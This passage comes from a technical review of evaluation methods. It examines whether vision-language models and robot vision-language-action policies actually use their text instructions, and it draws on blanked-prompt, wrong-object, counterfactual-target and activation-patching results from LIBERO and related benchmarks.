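SteerViT scores 52.3 points higher than DINOv2 when the prompt names the right object, but only 4.0 points higher when it names the wrong one. This is the pattern of system B, and about 92% of the gain depends on the right description. SteerViT needs about a third more computation per picture than DINOv2, but the right-object and wrong-object runs use the same computation, parameters and training, so none of these can explain the 48-point difference between the two runs.

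The remaining 4 points are an average of very different results. When the prompt named the wrong object, SteerViT scored 22 points above DINOv2 on suburban scenes and 13 points below it on street scenes.

CLIP's result is a useful check on the test. Here the same text vector is added to every CLIP picture vector, so the text hardly changes which pictures are most alike. Ruthardt and colleagues describe general vision-language models as only mildly sensitive to the wrong object. That fits InternVL3-1B, but Qwen3-VL-2B lost almost 24 points.

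Naming the wrong object directs the system to something else, so it is not a neutral control. Suppose a system registers only whether the named object is present. If the prompt names a blender, the picture with the fruit bowl looks the same to the system as every other picture without a blender. A quarter of those contain a fruit bowl, so the system would be right 25% of the time. SAM3, which is built to find described objects, scores close to that, at 28.3%. SteerViT's 47.7% suggests that it keeps more information about objects the prompt does not mention.

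An empty prompt would avoid this misdirection, but Ruthardt and colleagues do not report testing one. In the closest setting they describe, every α is multiplied by zero, which removes the text's influence and turns SteerViT back into DINOv2. With an empty prompt, the added layers would still be active, so the result would show what they contribute when the text names no object.

Ruthardt and colleagues also compared SteerViT with a version that adds the text only after DINOv2's last layer. That version scored 93.3% on the retrieval test, so most of the gain comes from having the text, and only 2.7 points come from putting it inside the encoder. Where the text was added mattered far more when the system had to recognise one particular mug among many. The table shows scores out of 100 on that test for prompts with two levels of detail.

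| Where the text enters | Category only ("mug") | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| After the last layer | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| Inside the encoder | 27.9 | 58.1 |
| Gain from putting it inside | 1.4 | 21.5 |

This is the two-system design with a vague prompt as the control. The gain almost disappears when the prompt leaves out the details, which is good evidence that putting the text inside the encoder helps the system use them. The vague prompt did slightly worse than plain DINOv2, which uses no text and scored 29.6.

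### When the instruction never changes

Removing a model's instruction sometimes doesn't hurt its performance because the instruction added no information. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* uses nine measures of agreement with human judgements to compare four models that rate how well a description fits a picture. The models often did about as well after training with an empty prompt as with "Describe the image," perhaps because that instruction told them nothing they needed to know.

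Without the instruction, 16 of the 36 results rose and 20 fell. Over half of the 36 changed by one point or less, but some drops were large, including 12.2 points for a LLaMA model on one dataset and 7.3 for an InternLM model on another. The researchers therefore kept the instruction, although the overall trends largely held without it.

An instruction that is the same for every example can't help a model tell a good description from a bad one. Write v for the picture, d for the description and t for the instruction. If t never varies, then in the data

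p(rating | v, d, t) = p(rating | v, d).

Training can build the task into the model's weights, so the model no longer needs instructions. But a model that has to describe some pictures and count objects in others needs the prompt to know which task it has. The larger drops may reflect the models' earlier training, in which instructions did matter, or ordinary variation between training runs. Both versions also included the description, which is text, so the result does not mean that the models could do without text.

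A constant prompt can still matter if the encoder isn't retrained for the task. Ruthardt and colleagues gave SteerViT the prompt "the dog" for every picture in a test of dog breeds, and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 89.1% for DINOv2. The prompt can't reveal the breed, but it may direct the encoder to the dog instead of the background. Repeating the test with "the car" would show whether the word itself matters. With similar prompts, accuracy fell on the other two tests, by 3.5 points for birds and 6.1 for cars.

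### Attention maps

Developers may also offer attention maps as evidence that the text guides the model's vision. An attention map shows how much weight the model gives to each part of the picture when it begins its answer. Some parts get a lot of weight whatever the question is, so a single map can be misleading.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, correct for this with a generic prompt. They make one map with the true question and another with the instruction "Write a general description of the image", then divide the first by the second, patch by patch. The table shows invented values for the question about the van's colour in the street photograph.

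| Patch | Weight with the question | Weight with the generic prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sky | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Van | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Bus | 0.030 | 0.030 | 1 |

The sky has the most weight in the original map, but only the van stands out after the division. The generic prompt is not neutral, since a general description of this street would mention the purple bus. If the question were about the bus, the model might give the bus a lot of weight under both prompts, and the ratio would not show this. Dividing by very small weights can also make a trivial change look large.

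The researchers applied the method to four models using TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. In most layers, the area containing the answer had a higher ratio than other areas of the same size. But the ratio was about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. A map that shifts towards the right area is therefore evidence that the question affected the model's processing, but not that the answer improved.

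When LLaVA-1.5 was given an enlarged crop of the correct area along with the original picture, its accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0% on questions where the answer took up less than 0.5% of the picture. Many of its errors evidently came from failing to make out small writing, even when its attention was already on the right spot.

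## Testing robot policies that take written instructions

A robot policy turns what a robot senses into movements. A vision-language-action model is a neural network policy that extends a vision-language model. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and produces a short series of movement commands. The robot carries these out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out.

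Evaluators can blank a policy's instruction just as they blank a question, but they need to interpret the result differently. Most policies have no way to decline, so they produce movements regardless of the text they receive. Evaluators also score the run against the original task, so a policy can succeed without an instruction by completing that task.

Most of these tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks in four suites of ten. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of the tasks and then test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test keeps the training instructions, objects and goals and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can do well on this test by remembering which movements go with which scene.

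### When the scene gives away the task

People who record robot demonstrations usually repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open cabinets without using the text. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the instruction can matter. Write v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

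I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the images are known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. If a scene appears with only one task, that uncertainty is zero, so the policy gains nothing in training from using the text. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction will do the right task at most one time in ten on average.

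Lian and colleagues tested this by training policies without instructions, so their results are partial-input baselines. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the one trained with them. On LIBERO, the result depended on the suite.

| Suite | Example of a task | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
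|---|---|---|---|
| Object | pick up the milk and place it in the basket | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | put the black bowl that is beside the cookie box on the plate | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | put the white mug on the plate and the chocolate pudding to its right | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | put the bowl on the stove | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Each scene in the first three suites is used for only one task, but all ten tasks in the goal suite share a scene. On the goal suite, the policy without instructions scored almost exactly one in ten, as expected if it couldn't tell which task it had been given.

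Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the policy trained without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, while a policy of the same design trained with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. A cue that identifies the task in the training scenes may therefore be useless in other scenes.

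### Blanking the instruction of a trained policy

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7 billion parameters, an empty instruction to test whether it still depends on instructions when the scene would be enough. Its success rate on the object suite hardly changed. They report a marked drop only on the long suite, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. They conclude that in practice the policy works from vision alone.

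Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense, either "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the robot followed nearly the same path and grasped the salad dressing. These were example runs, so they do not show how often the same thing would happen across tasks. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a control that replaces every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", so the robot still receives an ordinary instruction, but one that does not specify the task.

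Two later studies measured how often several policies succeeded when given an empty instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran 500 episodes for each LIBERO result on π0.5 (from the company Physical Intelligence) and SmolVLA (a much smaller policy), and 50 for each result on OpenVLA-OFT. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested π0.5, its predecessor π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with the true instruction, then with an empty one.

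| Policy | Study | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | not given | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 98.4% → 98.2% | 97.6% → 83.2% | 94.5% → 85.0% | 97.9% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.8% → 68.2% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
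| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 98.8% → 26.8% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 95.8% → 3.4% |
| SmolVLA | Grant and colleagues | 89.2% → 0.0% | not given | not given | not given |

On the goal suite, every policy fell to 12% or less, as expected when ten tasks share a scene. These figures are hard to reconcile with *LIBERO-Plus*, which reported a marked drop only on the long suite. For the same policy, Fang and colleagues found a loss of 9.5 points on the long suite and 87.9 on the goal suite. Another result from Fei and colleagues also conflicts with the claim that such policies ignore their instructions completely. Rewording the instructions lowered the scores of ten policies by an average of 25.3 points, but would not have affected a policy that ignored the text.

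On the object suite, success with an empty instruction ranged from 0% to 98.2%. Lian and colleagues' policy reached 99.6% on that suite without ever receiving an instruction, so the images contain enough information to identify the task. Some policies trained with instructions can't act on that information when the instruction is empty. The unfamiliar-input objection applies here, since these policies had an instruction in every training example.

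SmolVLA also failed with some prompts that contained text. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the true instruction and in none of 12 with an irrelevant instruction or a single token. It evidently needs more than just any text, but these controls can't show whether it uses the instruction's meaning or only recognizes a string it saw in training.

A second SmolVLA checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights), trained on another simulated benchmark called MetaWorld, behaved very differently. When an empty instruction replaced the true one, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 82.0% on easy tasks and from 62.0% to 41.0% on hard tasks. Both the training and the scenes differ from those in the LIBERO test, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

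A result with an empty instruction therefore applies only to the combination of policy, training and scene tested. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, comes close to ignoring its instructions on the object suite but does not ignore them on the goal suite. Results can also vary for the same policy and suite, as the two studies of π0.5 on the object suite differ by 25 points. Grant and colleagues started every episode of a task from the same layout, so their 500 episodes cover only ten starting layouts. That may explain part of the gap, and differences between the checkpoints may explain more of it. A useful report specifies the checkpoint, the suite, the starting layouts and the exact control text.

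### What a reaction to an empty instruction shows

A policy that succeeds less often without an instruction depends on more than the images, but it may still make little use of what the instruction says. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares the effect of an empty instruction with the effects of smaller changes to the instruction on two policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

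They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and changed the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- replacing the object's name with that of an object found in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

To find out where in the network each change had its effect, they used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. The method has three steps:

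1. Run the policy with the true instruction and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same images with the changed instruction, and measure the error E between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer put back the activations saved in the first.

The effect of that layer is

E(changed instruction, layer restored) − E(changed instruction).

If restoring one layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Testing each layer this way takes a separate run, so Wulff and Cangelosi first screened the layers with attribution patching, a faster approximation. Its results agreed closely with the full method for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the screening results for π0.5 are less reliable.

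Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, but only weakly to instructions that named an absent object. For GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. If the policy relied on the object's name to choose its target, naming an absent object should have had a much larger effect. An evaluator who had tried only the empty instruction could have concluded that the policies used every part of the text.

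Changing "left" to "right" alters the predicted movement, so some of the instruction's content does affect it. But Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration and never ran the robot, so, as they acknowledge, their results don't show that the robot would then go right. The long tasks are also poorly suited to testing whether policies use object names, because Lian and colleagues' policy succeeded on 86.0% of them without instructions. The same policies might react more to a changed name on the goal suite.

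Grant and colleagues also found that policies can encode differences between prompts without acting on them. A simple classifier identified the type of prompt from the policies' late activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes.

### Two possible targets in one scene

A stronger test keeps the scene and asks for a different task that the robot could also do there. As with the question about the van, the right response is known, and a policy that ignores the text will go to the wrong object. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" with both objects on the table. Success at the new task fell nearly to zero, and the robot often went for the soup.

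Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks. For each run, they record whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completes the new task. They also record the same two outcomes for the task the scene had in training.

| Policy | Touches named object | Touches usual object | Completes named task | Completes usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
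| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 shows how misleading the blank test can be. On LIBERO's object suite, an empty instruction cut its success from 98.8% to 26.8%, so it seemed to depend heavily on the text. In the corresponding part of LIBERO-CF, where the instruction named a different object, it never completed the named task and completed the usual one 45.0% of the time. It did the usual task more often with a contradictory instruction than with none. The likeliest explanation is that π0 needed an instruction of a familiar kind, but not that particular one.

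Failing the new task doesn't prove that the policy ignored the instruction, because the robot may lack the skill. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from one group of scenes and repeated the same instructions. Average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the usual object had been drawing the robot away from tasks it could do. The remaining failures, 60% of the runs, may reflect a lack of skill. Recording whether the robot attempts the usual task and which object it touches first helps to separate these causes.

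Xie and Alanwar give the clearest evidence that whether a policy follows its instruction depends on the scene as well as the policy. They trained one policy on two kinds of scene, then swapped the instruction for that of another task. The policy followed the new instruction in 98% of trials in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% where the layout had identified the task during training. In the latter scenes, another policy, π0.5, carried out the new instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither the new task nor the original one in 42%.

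They also tried the reverse by adding to every training image a visual tag that identified the task. The policy never learned to use the tag, because the instructions were already enough to fit the training data. So whether a policy uses a cue depends on what else in its training gives the same information.

Tests with competing targets also work outside the laboratory kitchen. In *EndoVLA-OOV*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer an endoscope, a flexible camera for looking inside the stomach, towards a target that is not yet in view. In a model stomach with two targets, they instructed the policy to find the white oval one and ignore the small round one, then the reverse. The endoscope found the requested target in 7 of 10 trials with each instruction.

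A policy that always went to the same target would have scored 10 out of 10 when asked for that target and 0 out of 10 when asked for the other. One that picked a target at random would average 5 out of 10 on each, but would succeed in 14 or more of the 20 trials about 6% of the time, so 20 trials are too few to rule out random choice. A trial counted as a success if the requested target stayed in view for five seconds within the 150-second limit. An endoscope that wandered past both targets could therefore succeed whichever one was requested. Counting how often it also found the other target would make the result easier to interpret.

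The team's other controls, in animal stomachs, support the same conclusion. In one stomach, the endoscope found the target in 9 of 10 trials with the usual instruction and 3 of 10 with an empty one. In another, it found the original target in all 10 trials with the usual instruction, but in only 2 of 10 when the instruction named a different region and target. In a third, it succeeded in all 10 trials when the same request was reworded.

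### Measuring the change in the movement itself

Success rates don't capture changes in movement that leave the outcome the same, such as a different path to the same object. To detect these changes, evaluators can compare the movement commands the policy produces for the same images under two different instructions.

Ng and colleagues did this with 2,012 recorded images from 78 episodes that the policy had not seen in training. For each image, the policy predicts 20 steps for two motors, or 40 numbers. If Aₙ is the prediction for image n with the original instruction and Aₙ′ the prediction with the replacement, the change is

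D = (1/N) × the sum over n of ‖Aₙ − Aₙ′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of 40 numbers. The policy builds its movements from random noise, so the researchers used the same noise every time. They also kept the image and the robot's state the same, which leaves the instruction as the only possible cause of a change. In a live run, by contrast, a small difference in the first movement changes the next image, and the two runs soon have different inputs.

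The table gives the results for one task, which was to search the lower part of the stomach for a small round nodule.

| Replacement instruction | Change in movement |
|---|---|
| Same target, wording not used in training | 58.1 |
| Empty | 43.4 |
| Shuffled words from another task's instruction | 35.9 |
| Other trained instructions, five in all | 28.8 to 48.6 |

The largest change came from the only sentence that asked for the same target in new words. A policy that understood it should have changed its movement very little. Ng and colleagues reasonably take the results as evidence that the content of the replacement affects the action, but a large D does not show that the policy understood the content. The evaluator also needs to know which way the movement should have changed. The smallest of the five changes from trained instructions, 28.8, came from the instruction to track the same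 kind of nodule, so familiar wording may have been easier for the policy to interpret. This policy had less training data than the one in the trials with two targets, which may explain some of its trouble with new wording.

The difference between movements with and without an instruction can also help to steer a robot. Fang and colleagues compute

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₁ is the action with the instruction, a₀ the action without it, and ω a number that sets how strongly the instruction counts. With ω above 1, the instruction has more influence than usual. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success at the named task from 13.2% to 16.8% when a₀ came from the same policy with an empty instruction. It reached 21.7% when a₀ came from a separate policy trained without instructions, perhaps because that policy gives a cleaner estimate of what the images alone suggest.

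### A reworded control in a study of object weight

Even when an instruction gives new information, a change in a robot's behaviour may come from the wording instead. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether robot policies lift an object differently when given evidence that it is heavier. One part of the study used 13 tasks with closed containers that hid their contents, so only the instruction could reveal the weight. The table shows the four conditions for the milk carton.

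| Condition | Object phrase in the instruction | Mass in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the milk | 31.7 g |
| Rephrase | the carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Empty | the empty carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Full | the full carton of milk | 308.9 g |

In the instruction "pick up the empty carton of milk and place it in the basket", "empty" describes the carton. The policy still received a complete instruction, so the results can't be compared with those from a blank prompt.

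SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% with Original to 12% with Full, and OpenVLA's fell from 81% to 49%. These two conditions alone can't show whether the wording or the extra weight caused the drop. Success fell nearly as much with Rephrase and Empty, which left the weight unchanged. No policy did more than 8 points worse with Full than with Empty, so the wording accounts for at least 51 of SmolVLA's 59 lost points and 24 of OpenVLA's 32. π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score in every condition.

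Xu also measured the first ten movement commands after the gripper closed on the object. Repeated runs differ a little even when nothing changes, so Xu divided the average distance between runs in two different conditions by the average distance between runs in the same condition. A ratio of 1 means the new condition changed the movement no more than repeating the run would.

Most ratios were close to 1. SmolVLA was the clear exception, with ratios for the vertical movement of 1.38 in the Full condition, 1.40 with Rephrase and 1.35 with Empty. It lifted more slowly in all three, even when the instruction described the carton as empty, so it was reacting to the new name. The Full result alone could have passed for an understanding of weight, because people also lift heavy objects more slowly.

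A second part of the study kept the instruction the same and showed open mugs and bowls of coffee or soup. Success again fell for every policy. No condition combined visible contents with the original weight, so the success rates can't separate the effect of the new appearance from that of the added mass. The early lifting commands are more informative. Two policies changed their lift, but both lifted the heavier objects faster.

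### Corrections, reversed corrections and retries

Instructions can also describe how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections of this kind help after a failure. They collected failed runs and had another model write a correction for each one. They then repeated each run from the same starting position with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with the original instruction and new random noise.

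Across three general-purpose policies, the correction rescued 12.8% of 390 failed runs, the reversed correction rescued 11.8%, and trying again without a correction rescued 28.2%. The retry's advantage may come partly from new noise, since the retry used it and the corrections did not. This does not affect the comparison between the two corrections, whose difference was not statistically significant for any of the policies.

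Park and colleagues suspected that the training data were responsible, because each demonstration has one instruction for the whole task. They trained policies on the same movements but with a description of each part, such as which way the arm was moving. These policies moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of runs, compared with about 53% for policies trained on the original instructions and 50% by chance. Task success did not rise consistently, possibly because many standard tasks can be completed without following the extra advice.

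The researchers therefore designed tasks that a robot can't complete without using the instruction. In one, the robot has to follow a given path around a transparent barrier, and in others it has to grasp a particular part of an object or put the object down in a place that only the instruction specifies. None of the policies they tested followed these instructions reliably, including those with the more detailed training.
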